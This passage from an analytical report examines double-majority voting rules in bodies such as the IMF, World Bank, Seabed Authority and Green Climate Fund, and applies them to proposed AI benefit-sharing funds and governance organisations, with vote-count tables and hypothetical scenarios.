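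The agreement reversed the rule for mining applications. Once the Authority's technical commission recommends an application, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of the voting members, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. Two of the four investors could therefore block the rejection of an application that everyone else opposed.

### Why the United States stayed out

Most industrialised countries joined after 1994, but the United States did not. The Clinton administration signed the new agreement and sent it to the Senate with the convention in October 1994. Treaties need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and the full Senate has never voted on this one. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to block approval.

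Many of the remaining objections had little to do with the Council's votes. Opponents disliked the convention's required payments on oil and gas from the outer continental shelf and its compulsory settlement of disputes. Some did not want the Authority to exist, and did not think American companies should need an international body's permission to mine the seabed, so a stronger position within the Authority could not satisfy them.

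The United States also had an alternative in a 1980 law that lets the government license American companies to mine the international seabed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under it. Other states dispute the legality of such permits, but the law means that the United States, which has its own mining companies, loses less by staying out.

### Germany's plan for the World Bank

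In 2003 Germany proposed double majorities for some decisions of the World Bank's Executive Board, which approves the Bank's loans. These decisions would have needed a majority of votes weighted by shareholding and a majority of developing countries. The German development ministry cited the GEF as its model, but requiring a separate majority of developing countries is closer to the ozone fund's rule.

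The ministry also wanted to raise the number of basic votes. It estimated that this would raise the 149 developing countries' share of the votes from 40 percent to 43 percent. They would still have been a minority, so only the double majority would have let them block a decision.

In 2004 Jakobeit, whose paper the ministry commissioned, suggested a two-year trial limited to projects, programmes and staffing. The Board would still decide budgets, general policy and strategy by consensus. This limit was meant to reassure the Bank's creditors. The Bank raises much of its money by selling bonds, and its top credit rating keeps its borrowing costs low. A rule that gave borrowing countries more control over its finances might have raised those costs. Jakobeit argued that regional development banks already required special majorities of their regional members for some decisions, apparently without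 financial harm.

Eight of the Board's 24 members represented constituencies that contained both industrialised and developing countries, so Jakobeit proposed that each of the eight cast two votes during the trial, one for each part of the constituency.

A permanent change would have required amending the Bank's founding articles. Jakobeit hoped that a successful trial would reduce resistance to an amendment, much as the GEF's pilot had let governments try an arrangement before committing to it. But the GEF's pilot was a new fund, and its participants had to reform it to win permanent approval under the treaties, whereas the countries that held most of the Bank's votes could decline to start a trial.

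Jakobeit reported a lukewarm response, which he blamed partly on ignorance of how the system would work. The timing was also awkward, because a US presidential election was approaching and most governments wanted to reform the Bank and the IMF together. The Bank never introduced the trial. In 2010 its members instead agreed to raise the developing and transition countries' share of the votes to about 47 percent.

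### The 2007 campaign at the IMF

The IMF lends to countries that have trouble repaying foreign debts or paying for imports. In 2007 the Bretton Woods Project, a British group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, published a paper by Chowla and colleagues that called for every IMF decision to require a majority of members as well as a majority of the weighted votes. Like the GEF's rule, this would count the votes of a single electorate in two ways.

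Chowla and colleagues reported that the 47 countries of sub-Saharan Africa made up a quarter of the IMF's membership but held 5.6 percent of the votes, while the European Union's 27 members held 32.1 percent and the United States 16.8 percent. Together, the European Union and the United States held just under half the votes and needed only one or two more countries to carry an ordinary decision. The proposed rule would also have required a majority of the IMF's members, then 185, so they would have needed 65 more countries.

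The IMF requires 70 or 85 percent of the votes for its most important decisions. The proposal would also have required the same percentages of member countries.

| Threshold | Members needed, out of 185 | Members able to block | Share of weighted votes able to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 93 | 93 | 50% or more |
| 70% | 130 | 56 | More than 30% |
| 85% | 158 | 28 | More than 15% |

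The sub-Saharan countries could have blocked any 85 percent decision alone, but would have needed nine allies to block a 70 percent decision. A weakness of the proposal, also shown in the last row, is that any 28 countries, however small, could have stopped an increase in the Fund's resources that all the others supported.

The campaigners thought their plan would be easier to accept than a redistribution of votes, in which one country's gain is another's loss. Under a double majority, rich countries would have kept all their weighted votes and the vetoes those votes gave them, but lost much of their power to pass decisions. Chowla and colleagues conceded that powerful countries would lose a little and argued that others would gain more, which gave powerful countries no obvious reason to agree.

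### Why the United States could refuse

The IMF amends its articles by a double majority with very unequal thresholds. Three-fifths of the members must accept the change, and those members must hold 85 percent of the votes. The United States could block any amendment because it held 16.8 percent of the votes, which left the other members short of 85 percent. The World Bank's articles set the same two thresholds, and the United States has enough votes to block amendments there too.

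Chowla and colleagues suggested that the Executive Board could commit itself to the new procedure at once, while governments worked on the amendment. This would have depended on the goodwill of the countries that could win votes under the existing rules. The campaigners themselves quoted Abbas Mirakhor of Iran, the Board's longest-serving member, who complained that consensus was eroding and that a minority of directors with large voting shares had pushed through crucial decisions.

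Developing countries had some leverage in 2007 because the IMF needed borrowers. Several Latin American governments had repaid their loans early, and Asian governments had built up reserves so that they would not need to borrow. But the financial crisis of 2008 brought many borrowers back, and the IMF's members chose a more modest reform that year, which tripled the basic votes and adjusted other voting shares.

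### Single-member vetoes in the Green Climate Fund

The Green Climate Fund pays for projects that help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. Climate Funds Update (2026) calls it the largest multilateral climate fund. Its Board has 12 members from developed countries and 12 from developing countries. The fund's governing instrument required the Board to make decisions by consensus and to develop a procedure for cases in which consensus failed. The Board first met in August 2012 and took almost seven years to develop that procedure.

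In 2014 developed-country members of the Green Climate Fund's Board proposed linking votes to contributions, according to Bose's *Intense discussions at GCF Board prior to adoption of decision on voting* (2019), written for Third World Network. Developing-country members refused, arguing that the Board gave every member an equal say. The fund's secretariat reviewed other institutions' voting systems in *Decision-making Procedures for the Board in the Absence of Consensus* (2015), but the Board still did not agree on a system.

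Meanwhile, any member of the Green Climate Fund's Board could block a project. In 2017 the United Kingdom refused to support grants for rural development in Argentina and Paraguay. In July 2018 the Board failed to approve almost $1 billion in projects at a single meeting, and the fund's executive director, Howard Bamsey, resigned, as Arkin (2018) reported in *At the UN's Green Climate Fund, the honeymoon is over*.

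The best-known veto came that October in Bahrain, where the Board considered a $100 million loan for a green development fund in Shandong, a Chinese province that relies heavily on coal. The United States argued that the $1.5 billion programme already had enough money from other lenders. Japan also had doubts but dropped its opposition after consultations, leaving the United States as the only opponent, according to *US-China trade war spills into Green Climate Fund* (2019). Tosi Mpanu Mpanu, a Congolese member who represented African countries, attributed the American position to the trade dispute with China.

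Because the Board decided by consensus, the United States could block the loan even though it had withheld $2 billion of its pledge to the fund. At the same meeting, the Board began planning its next replenishment but rejected a voting procedure that its co-chairs had proposed, Devex reported.

### A division among developing countries

Some of the countries most exposed to climate change sided with donors in calling for a voting system, because deadlock delayed their funding. Emerging economies resisted, according to *Developing world split on climate finance at UN flagship fund* (2019). Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Iran held out longest, according to Climate Home News' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects*.

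These governments feared that voting would put developing countries at a disadvantage. Developing countries held half the seats, but they have less in common with one another than donors do, so a united donor group could win over the poorest countries and outvote the larger emerging economies. Under consensus, Saudi Arabia could protect its interests without allies.

China had just lost a loan to a single veto, and its Board member asked for a low voting threshold. Brazil's member, Reinaldo Salgado, said that the lack of a voting rule was not the fund's central problem, but that it was undesirable for one member to be able to veto a decision.

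Several donors made new contributions to the replenishment conditional on a voting rule and described its absence as a "governance crisis". Developing-country members rejected that description. Egypt's member said nobody had shown them enough evidence that the lack of a rule was a significant problem.

### The bargain of July 2019

The co-chairs, from Sudan and the United Kingdom, opened the July 2019 meeting in Songdo by proposing a concurrent majority, which would require two-thirds of all voting members and two-thirds of those in each group. The United States wanted a threshold of 75 percent of the Board. Egypt's member thought any three members of a group should be able to block a policy decision. France and China preferred a lower threshold.

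When a second draft also failed, the co-chairs asked eight members to settle the matter. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Uruguay and Armenia negotiated with France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States through the night of 8 July, and the Board adopted their text at about three in the morning. Under the new rule, which the British co-chair Josceline Wheatley called a "double lock", a decision passes with the support of at least four-fifths of the members present and voting, unless four or more developing-country members or four or more developed-country members vote against it.

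The next table shows how many members could block a decision under each rule if all 24 voted.

| Rule | Supporter | Members able to block |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus only | In force until July 2019 | Any one |
| Two-thirds of the Board and of each group | Co-chairs | Five from one group |
| 75% of the Board | United States | Any seven |
| Veto for three members of a group | Egypt, for policy decisions | Three from one group |
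| Four-fifths, with fewer than four opponents in each group | Adopted | Any five, or four from one group |

The Board also excluded some subjects from voting, so each member keeps a veto over them. They include:

- policies that would bar particular developing countries from any of the fund's financial instruments or terms
- contribution policies that allow donors to restrict their money to certain regions or sectors
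- changes to the voting procedure or the Board's other rules
- decisions that conflict with the fund's arrangements with the parties to the UN climate convention
- closing the fund or moving its headquarters.

The first two exclusions met demands from Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Salgado had pointed out that other institutions, led by some of the same donors, had stopped giving grants to certain developing countries. Emerging economies feared the fund would do the same to them, perhaps with the votes of poorer countries that stood to gain. The exclusions let these economies give up their veto over individual projects without risking their right to apply for money.

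The least developed countries gained less protection. Jeremiah Sokan of Liberia observed that they had only one seat of their own, so they would need three allies in the developing-country group to block a decision. But they had also suffered from other countries' vetoes.

### What the double lock adds

If all 24 members vote, a decision needs 20 votes. Any five opponents can block it, so the limit within each group matters only when there are exactly four opponents, all from the same group. Of the 12,951 combinations in which at least 20 members support a proposal, the group limit blocks 990, or about 8 percent. As in the ozone committee, most of the protection comes from equal seats and a high overall threshold.

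Abstentions make the separate majorities more important in the ozone committee, but they make the group limit redundant in the Green Climate Fund. If 19 or fewer of the Fund's members vote, any four opponents can prevent a four-fifths majority.

The Green Climate Fund's rule also allows a project to pass without any support from one of the two groups. If all 12 developing-country members vote for a project, three developed-country members vote against it and the other nine abstain, the project passes with 12 of the 15 votes cast, exactly four-fifths. The ozone committee would reject a proposal that had no support from one of its groups. Like the Seabed Authority's chambers, the Green Climate Fund's groups can block a decision, but only through votes against it.

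Before any vote, the co-chairs must jointly determine that the Board has exhausted all efforts at consensus. They consider how often the Board has discussed the matter, how many members object and whether the decision is urgent. If someone challenges their finding, four-fifths of the voting members must confirm it.

The text is less clear about what happens when the co-chairs think further talks could succeed. In 2021 they thought so about a policy for measuring project results. Third World Network reported that developed-country members objected, apparently because they wanted a vote, while some developing-country members defended the co-chairs. One co-chair comes from each group, so either side may be able to delay a vote even when it lacks the numbers to win one.

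### The votes since 2019

The Shandong loan proposal returned in November 2019, unchanged according to the Green Climate Fund's *Consideration of funding proposals* (2019). This time Japan joined the United States in opposing it. Both said the money should go to more vulnerable countries, and the United States also raised concerns about intellectual property. Paul Oquist of Nicaragua called the opposition political discrimination and asked for an immediate vote.

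The Board approved the loan by 19 votes to two, with one abstention, according to the Green Climate Fund's *Board decisions*. Australia abstained (Bose, 2019, *USD 407 million approved for climate projects, including from China and Palestine*). The project needed 17 of the 21 votes cast, and a group veto would have required four opponents instead of two. The same proposal had failed a year earlier when one member objected, so this vote is unusually clear evidence that a voting rule can change a result.

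At the same meeting, the United States objected to a $26.3 million water project in Gaza. It did not recognise Palestine as eligible for the fund's money, but it stayed out of the decision and let the project pass by consensus. Its representative said this was because of the project's potential benefits, though the United States may have seen little point in forcing another vote it would lose.

In July 2024 the Board voted on $151 million for farming and climate resilience in Djibouti, Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia and South Sudan. Sweden had asked for stricter conditions, which the members for Mali and the Gambia had resisted, but the Board reached consensus on the terms. The United States still opposed the project under a federal policy on countries involved in human trafficking. Its member cast the only vote against it, according to GCF Watch's *UPDATES* (2024).

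Both projects had wide support and one or two opponents, so neither vote showed what would happen if donors and recipients opposed each other as groups. The rule would then let either side block the decision.

The Green Climate Fund's Board uses a different procedure to choose among candidates. Members vote by secret ballot, in as many rounds as necessary, until one option has two-thirds of the ballots. In March 2023 the Board voted in closed session to appoint Mafalda Duarte as executive director from a shortlist of three. *Next steps in the event that a Board member is unable to join consensus* sets out the steps the Board added in 2022 for cases in which a member refuses to accept the result.

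The Green Climate Fund's readiness to vote is some evidence that cumbersome procedure discourages voting in the GEF. The GEF normally requires a wait before a vote, whereas the Green Climate Fund held its project votes at the meetings where consensus failed. But the Green Climate Fund's members had recently experienced years of vetoes, which may also explain their readiness to vote.

### Did the rule bring in more money?

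Three and a half months after the Board adopted the rule, donors met in Paris and pledged $9.78 billion, including credit for early payment. That was about $500 million more than at the fund's first pledging conference in 2014, even though some earlier contributors, including the United States, pledged nothing. Johannes Linn, who ran the replenishment, calculated that the total would have been about $5.9 billion if the donors at the meeting had repeated their earlier pledges.

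The timing supports the donors' claim that the lack of a voting rule was holding back their money. But Germany and Norway promised to double their contributions before the Board adopted the rule, so the rule cannot explain the whole increase.

The rule has not kept every donor in the fund. The United States pledged $3 billion for 2024–2027 after losing the Shandong vote. In 2025 a new administration cancelled that pledge and another $1 billion left over from the first round. In January 2026 the United States gave up its Board seat as it withdrew from the climate convention. No voting rule in the fund was likely to prevent these decisions, which were part of the new administration's wider retreat from climate agreements.

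Donors and recipients still disagree about who should pay. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *GCF launches third replenishment process after heated wrangles* that the Green Climate Fund (GCF) Board opened the fund's third replenishment in July 2026 after a heated dispute over developed countries' calls for a wider group of contributors.

### The loss and damage fund

Governments agreed in 2022 to create what became the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, for countries harmed by climate change, and settled its structure a year later in Dubai. Developing countries have 14 of the 26 seats on its board, and developed countries have 12. If consensus fails, the board can decide by a four-fifths majority of the members present and voting, with no separate count for each group.

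The single threshold still prevents either group from deciding alone when everyone votes. A decision needs 21 votes, so the 14 developing-country members need seven votes from the other group, and the 12 developed-country members need nine. Any six members can block a decision, whereas four members of one group are enough at the Green Climate Fund.

Developing countries won a majority of the board seats but had to compromise on other issues. Many of them objected to the World Bank hosting the fund, while developed countries argued that the Bank would help it start sooner and attract more money. Contributions are voluntary, and by February 2026 pledges totaled only about $817 million, according to Climate Funds Update. The United States left the board in March 2025, and Australia took its seat.

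### The proposed plastics fund

Governments began negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution in 2022. Many developing countries want a new fund dedicated to the treaty and cite the ozone fund as a precedent. Many donors would rather use the GEF. The choice would also affect voting, because the GEF already uses a double weighted majority, while a new fund could require separate majorities of donors and recipients.

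The negotiators have also disagreed about their own voting rules. They spent much of their 2023 session in Paris debating whether two-thirds of the countries could adopt a treaty text if consensus failed. Saudi Arabia, India and others opposed this, and the talks continued without resolving the question. A session in Geneva in August 2025 ended without an agreed treaty, and governments met again in February 2026 to elect a new chair.

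### When states accept a double majority

The effect of a double majority depends on the voting rule it replaces. At the Green Climate Fund, any single member could previously block a decision, so the double majority made it easier for both sides to get projects approved. At the IMF and the World Bank, rich countries could already win votes, so a double majority would have made it harder for them to pass decisions. In a new institution, neither side yet has a voting advantage to give up.

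Each side must also need the other. Industrialised countries could have kept their money and technology out of the Seabed Authority, and developing countries had enough ratifications to start the Authority without them. Donors to the Green Climate Fund could withhold their next contributions, but they could not change its voting rule without the developing-country members' consent. The IMF's borrowers had less to withhold, especially once the financial crisis increased their need for loans.

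Governments find it easier to give up a veto if they can keep it for the subjects they care about most. This helped win over the Green Climate Fund's last opponents, but it was not enough at the World Bank. Germany's plan there exempted budgets and strategy, but the countries in control would still have had to share power over loans without getting anything they needed in return.

The cases provide weaker evidence on whether a double majority can bring a reluctant power into an agreement. The revised seabed rules satisfied most industrialised states, but the United States could mine under its own law, and a minority in its Senate was large enough to block ratification.

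## 2023–2026: Using a double majority in an AI benefit-sharing fund

AI benefit-sharing means giving countries that do not build advanced AI some of the gains from it. They might receive money, computing power, access to models, or training. A benefit-sharing fund would divide its members into AI-developing states, where companies build the most capable models, and AI-using states, which mainly use models built elsewhere.

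The form of the benefit affects how much a vote is worth. Once a donor has paid money into a fund, the fund's council can spend it over that donor's objection. Access to a model is less secure, because the company running it can switch it off. Cloud computing credits can also lapse, whereas chips installed in a regional centre remain there. In November 2026, participants at a summit in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of AI processors, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Recipients could have more control over such a pool than over credits, though they would still need suppliers to replace old chips.

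### The UN's plans for a fund

The main proposal for a global fund is in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The body's members, who served in a personal capacity, wanted to "put a floor under the AI divide". According to GZERO Media's *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech* (2024), the fund would collect public and private donations and help supply models, computing power and training to countries with few resources of their own. Wendy Hall, a member of the body, warned that without such a fund the world risked "going down the same route as we did with climate change".

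Governments responded cautiously in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on technology. They asked the UN Secretary-General only for "voluntary financing options" (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*), which ruled out assessed contributions like the ozone fund's.

The UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) outlined a Global Fund for AI with initial funding of $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, the fund would help the least equipped countries acquire a minimum of computing power, data, skills and models. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and others, "including representatives of beneficiaries", would guide its operational decisions. The description of the committee does not specify a voting rule or how many seats donors and beneficiaries would have, so beneficiaries could have half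 the seats or only one or two.

The plan offers the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as a model and recommends a board with "balanced representation". The Global Fund's board votes in two blocs, one for donors and one for the countries and communities that use its money, and a motion needs two-thirds of each. The AI fund would have a double majority if it copied this voting rule, but the UN's summary of the model does not mention the rule.

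In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a $3 billion target for a global AI fund, an amount he said was less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). In July, he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund (*UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*, The Eastleigh Voice).

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva that month, could not settle the question because the General Assembly had designed it as a forum for exchanging views, with no power to negotiate. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) had suggested that the Dialogue work toward a framework for sharing computing power, including a voluntary trust fund or a system of credits. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote an 18-page summary of the session, according to the Center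 on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The next session is in New York in May 2027.

The UN has used parity between developed and developing countries elsewhere in its work on AI. A June draft resolution (United Nations, 2025) provided for the UN's scientific panel to have one co-chair from each group. But the panel gives advice and has no money to allocate, so donors give up little by accepting parity there.

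### China's organisation

China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) already has a voting rule. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Cuba, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

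WAICO is broader than a fund, and its purposes include wider access to AI, help with training and common technical standards. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) explained that its Council must seek consensus and, if that fails, can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting. At least two-thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, the quorum is 26. If only 26 attend and all vote, 18 votes can pass a decision.

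The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warned that two members would then form a quorum and one vote could be enough to pass a decision. That could happen only if the other member abstained, since if both voted, both votes would be needed for a two-thirds majority.

Members will contribute according to the classes that the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, uses to charge its own members. The Council may also consider a country's level of development, and it may accept money from companies. None of this affects voting, so China could lose a vote however much it paid.

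Adding separate majorities to WAICO would strengthen China's position. If China were the only AI-developing member, it would be the only voter in its group and could veto any decision.

### A double majority among founding members

Forethought has proposed an explicit double majority for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. This double majority would not protect AI-using states. The proposal appears in an unfinished research note whose author expected many of the details to be wrong.

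The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would vote in proportion to their equity in the project:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founding members together | 15% |
| Countries that agree not to train frontier models | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

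Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States alone, or any four of the nine founding members, could block a major decision.

Countries outside the founding group could not, because even if all the remaining equity carried votes, they would have 33 percent of the votes, just short of the third they would need. In practice they would have less, because companies could buy equity but not vote.

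States that agreed to stop training frontier models would receive cheap, restricted access to the project's AI and a share of its equity. Half of that equity would be divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population. These states would receive benefits under a fixed formula but could not stop the founders from changing it. Forethought acknowledged that the small membership was unjust to most of the world's people, but argued that it might be the only feasible way to give several countries real influence over AGI.

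### A fund with 100 members

Suppose a benefit-sharing fund has 100 members, of which 12 are AI-developing states and 88 are AI-using states. The United States provides 45 percent of the money, China 25 percent, and ten smaller developers 3 percent each. The AI-using states pay nothing, and every member votes.

Under the ozone treaty's rule, a decision needs 67 votes, including those of at least seven developers and 45 users. The ten smaller developers and 57 users can therefore outvote the United States and China, although they provide only 30 percent of the money. The United States and China can block a decision if four of the ten smaller developers side with them.

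Under the GEF's rule, a decision needs the support of 60 members and of states that provide 60 percent of the money. The United States can block a decision alone because all the other members together provide only 55 percent. China can block one if six of the smaller developers join it, but with only five, the supporters would still provide the required 60 percent. Any 41 AI-using states can also block a decision.

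| States in favour | Members | Money | Ozone rule | GEF rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten smaller developers and 57 users | 67 | 30% | Passes | Fails on money |
| United States, China and 65 users | 67 | 70% | Fails: two developers of 12 | Passes |
| United States, five smaller developers and 61 users | 67 | 60% | Fails: six developers of 12 | Passes |
| All 12 developers and 48 users | 60 | 100% | Fails: needs 67 votes | Passes |

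The smaller developers would gain the most from the ozone rule, because no decision could pass without at least five of the ten, even if the United States and China agreed. Under the GEF rule, those two countries could pass a decision without any of the ten if 58 users supported it.

AI-using states are also better protected under the ozone rule, because 34 votes can block a decision, compared with 41 under the GEF rule. When every state votes, this protection comes from the two-thirds threshold, as it does in the ozone treaty today. The 12 developers need 55 users to reach that threshold, ten more than a majority of the user group.

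The fund could still have one count that weights votes by contribution without giving the United States a veto. The coffee agreement limited any member to 40 percent of its group's votes. If this fund capped the U.S. share of the weighted vote at 40 percent and divided the excess among the other contributors, they could together reach 60 percent without the United States. But the cap would also give the United States less reason to provide 45 percent of the money.

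### If China counts as a recipient

China is an Article 5 party in the ozone treaty and negotiates alongside the Group of 77, so it might ask to join the AI-using group. The fund would then have 11 developers and 89 users.

Under the ozone rule, China would lose much of its blocking power. It needs five others from its group to stop a decision as a developer, but would need 33 allies from across the membership as a user. China might find them among WAICO's 37 other founding members, but those members would not all vote with China on every question.

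The United States would also lose a potential ally in its own group. It could still block a decision with five of the smaller developers, but it could no longer do so with China and four of them. Supporters would need six of the ten smaller developers to pass a decision over American opposition, rather than the seven they would need if China were in the group and also objected.

Under the GEF rule, the change of label would make no difference as long as China continued to pay. But if China joined as a non-paying recipient and nobody replaced its money, the American share would rise from 45 percent of the total to exactly 60 percent, enough for the United States to meet the money test alone. The ten smaller developers would have the other 40 percent, just short of what they would need to block a decision.

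| | China as a developer | China as a user |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone rule: developers needed to pass a decision | 7 of 12 | 6 of 11 |
| Ozone rule: allies China needs to block | 5 developers, or any 33 members | Any 33 members |
| GEF rule, if China pays 25% | United States can block alone | No change |
| GEF rule, if China pays nothing | Not applicable | United States can also meet the money test alone |

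China's classification thus matters directly under the ozone rule, but under the GEF rule it matters only by changing what China pays. An ozone-style fund's budget would also depend on the classification, because only one group pays. If China were outside that group, the fund would lose a quarter of its budget unless the remaining developers paid more.

### Where to draw the line

The UN's 2025 plan sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers", according to their computing power, data, skills and other resources. It uses the tiers to match countries with suitable finance. The tiers would work less well as voting groups, because a country's AI capacity does not always correspond to its wealth.

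The Netherlands, for example, makes the machines that print advanced chips but mostly uses AI models from abroad. It would probably count as an AI-using state but would not need grants. India fits both groups. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) named it as a country with growing AI capabilities, and Camelli and de Mooij cited a count of at least five AI computing hubs there. India also has a large population that could benefit from cheaper access to foreign models.

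Rich AI-using states could weaken the protection for poor ones. Suppose 30 of the 88 users are rich and vote with the 12 developers. Under the ozone rule, this coalition needs only 25 of the 58 poorer states, or 43 percent, to reach 67 votes. It would then include 55 users, more than the 45 needed for a majority in that group. A decision about grants could pass even if most of the states eligible for them opposed it.

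The fund could avoid this by grouping states according to whether they can receive its money. This would restore the ozone fund's distinction between recipients and everyone else, and AI capacity would only determine who qualifies. It would also put the Netherlands and the United States in the same group, although they might disagree about how much access American companies should provide to their models.

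States would also change groups as their industries grew, and they would do so more often if the fund succeeded, because the UN plan aims to move countries up the tiers. Suppose five users became developers, making the groups 17 and 83. A decision would then need the votes of nine developers. If the five new developers still sided with the users, they would need only four of the original 12 developers to join them, instead of seven, so the original developers would lose much of their protection.

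Both sides would therefore have reasons to dispute which group a state belongs in. A government might want to remain a recipient so it keeps its grants, while its allies might want its vote in the donor group. The fund could reduce these disputes by fixing each state's group for a whole funding period, then reassigning states by a published measure. Computing power within a country's borders would be a poor measure on its own, because a state can host large foreign data centres without building any models.

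Under the GEF rule, the same five states would gain no voting power from their new industries until they contributed money. The fund would still have to decide who was eligible for grants, but that decision would not affect the vote count.

### When companies own the resources

Governments own the money they contribute to the GEF, but companies own most of the computing power and models that an AI fund would share. A vote by the fund's members could not compel a company to provide them. The company's home government would have to buy them, order the company to supply them or persuade it to donate them.

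Camelli and de Mooij pointed out that smaller states may therefore end up negotiating with companies as well as governments. They cited figures showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations around the world use for AI work.

How the fund values computing power could decide who has a veto. Suppose the whole American contribution to the 100-member fund consists of computing power, valued at the companies' usual prices. If the fund's accountants reduced that value by a fifth because the companies' costs were lower, the American share would fall from 45 percent to just under 40 percent. The United States would then need an ally to block a decision under the GEF rule.

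Company donations raise the same problem. If American companies donated computing power worth 37.5 percent of the fund's original total and the United States received the credit, its share would rise to 60 percent and it could meet the money test alone. If no state received the credit, the donation would not change the votes, though the companies might still gain influence by threatening to stop donating.

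The UN's 2025 plan would give an advisory role to a group that includes civil society and smaller donors, "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". It also suggested that large technology platforms might donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, the platforms would have to handle $6 trillion in such transactions to raise $3 billion.

### What AI-using states could withhold

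Developing countries won equal votes in the ozone fund partly because their future use of CFCs could undo the cuts that industrialised countries were making. An AI-using state has comparable leverage only if its refusal to cooperate would deprive AI-developing states of something they care about.

Access to markets is the most obvious thing to withhold. The UN's plan described varied data, varied uses and access to "interoperable international markets" as essential even for the leading AI countries. A government could ban a foreign company's models, buy a rival's models for its public services, or tax foreign AI. A threat to switch suppliers is more credible than a threat to do without AI, and competition between American and Chinese companies makes switching possible. Most countries' markets are small, so the threat would be much stronger if many countries acted together.

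Data offers less leverage. Developers need text, speech and records from many countries to make their systems work well there, and Okolo and Raji noted that systems trained on Western data often fail to account for conditions elsewhere. But a developer that has copied a dataset no longer needs permission to obtain it. The data is also most valuable to companies that already want a country's market, and a developer that expects little profit there may accept a system that works poorly.

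Minerals are important to the supply of chips and electrical equipment, but the countries that produce them do not form a natural bloc with other AI-using states. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which is used mainly in batteries. China dominates rare earth refining, but the leverage this gives it over the United States would help other countries only if China chose to use it for them.

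Some governments have a strong position because they can quickly provide the land, electricity and building permission that data centres need, and companies may prefer to build there. But more than 150 countries have no AI computing hubs, according to the figures Camelli and de Mooij cited, so most countries have no facilities to threaten. A country with cheap power is also likely to use it to attract a data centre, and has little reason to risk that investment to win votes for 87 other countries.

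Legitimacy is harder to measure. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) valued the UN as the only forum where every member country has an equal seat. If most AI-using states rejected a fund, its donors could hardly present it as a global agreement.

A powerful state may give up some control for this kind of approval, as the United States did in the satellite organisation Intelsat. According to Forethought, the United States could have built a communications satellite system alone but wanted the public-relations benefits of an international one. Under Intelsat's interim rules, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, which required some European support. After a 60-day delay, the additional requirement fell to 8.5 percent, which the United States could meet without any European votes, so the delay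 was its main concession for legitimacy.

### Whether the leverage is enough

The comparison with ozone may fail because refusing foreign AI would hurt AI-using states more than anyone else. India and China could have kept using cheap CFCs outside the ozone treaty, and industrialised countries would have suffered some of the damage. A country that refuses foreign AI loses a useful technology, while the companies that make it can sell elsewhere.

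A country's promise not to build dangerous AI is also worth little if the country could not build it anyway. Forethought listed ways that other countries might pressure the United States into a joint project. Several of the strongest, such as withholding processors or the machines that make them, depended on the chip industry. Few AI-using states could make those threats, and most that could are already rich.

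Collective action would also be difficult, because using their markets as leverage would require dozens of governments to turn down separate offers of cheap access or investment. The United States has also shown little interest in shared control. In September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

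One reply is that the UN is not asking for much. Its $3 billion target is less than the roughly $4.5 billion that donors have pledged to the GEF's latest round, where recipients also have limited leverage. A threat that could never force companies to share their most valuable models might still persuade governments to pay for training and a few computing centres. Forethought made a similar point about the United States, arguing that other countries' threats need not be very credible if their demands are modest.

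Competition for influence also helps. China has offered AI-using states equal votes in WAICO, and Magliveras noted a suggestion that China will use the organisation's work to shape discussions at the UN. Governments that want to limit China's influence may have to make a competing offer. A state can join WAICO and still accept money from a Western-backed fund.

The closest parallel with ozone is that harm from AI can cross borders. If a country cannot test advanced models or respond to incidents, the result is "a detection, response and remedy problem for everyone", as Bąk and colleagues put it. States that develop AI would have their own reasons to pay for trained regulators and incident teams abroad, just as industrialised countries had reasons to pay for CFC substitutes. Other governments would have more leverage if these states also needed them to report incidents or admit inspectors.

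This argument supports funding more strongly than shared votes. A donor worried about weak regulators can train them through its own aid agency and keep full control of the money. AI-using states would have a better claim to a veto if donors needed something they could not get from one country at a time, such as a common reporting system or a market open on the same terms everywhere. These states would also have to demand the veto before the fund opened, because once grants began, any recipient that held out for a veto would risk losing its own grant.

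## 2023–2026: Using a double majority in an AI safety agreement

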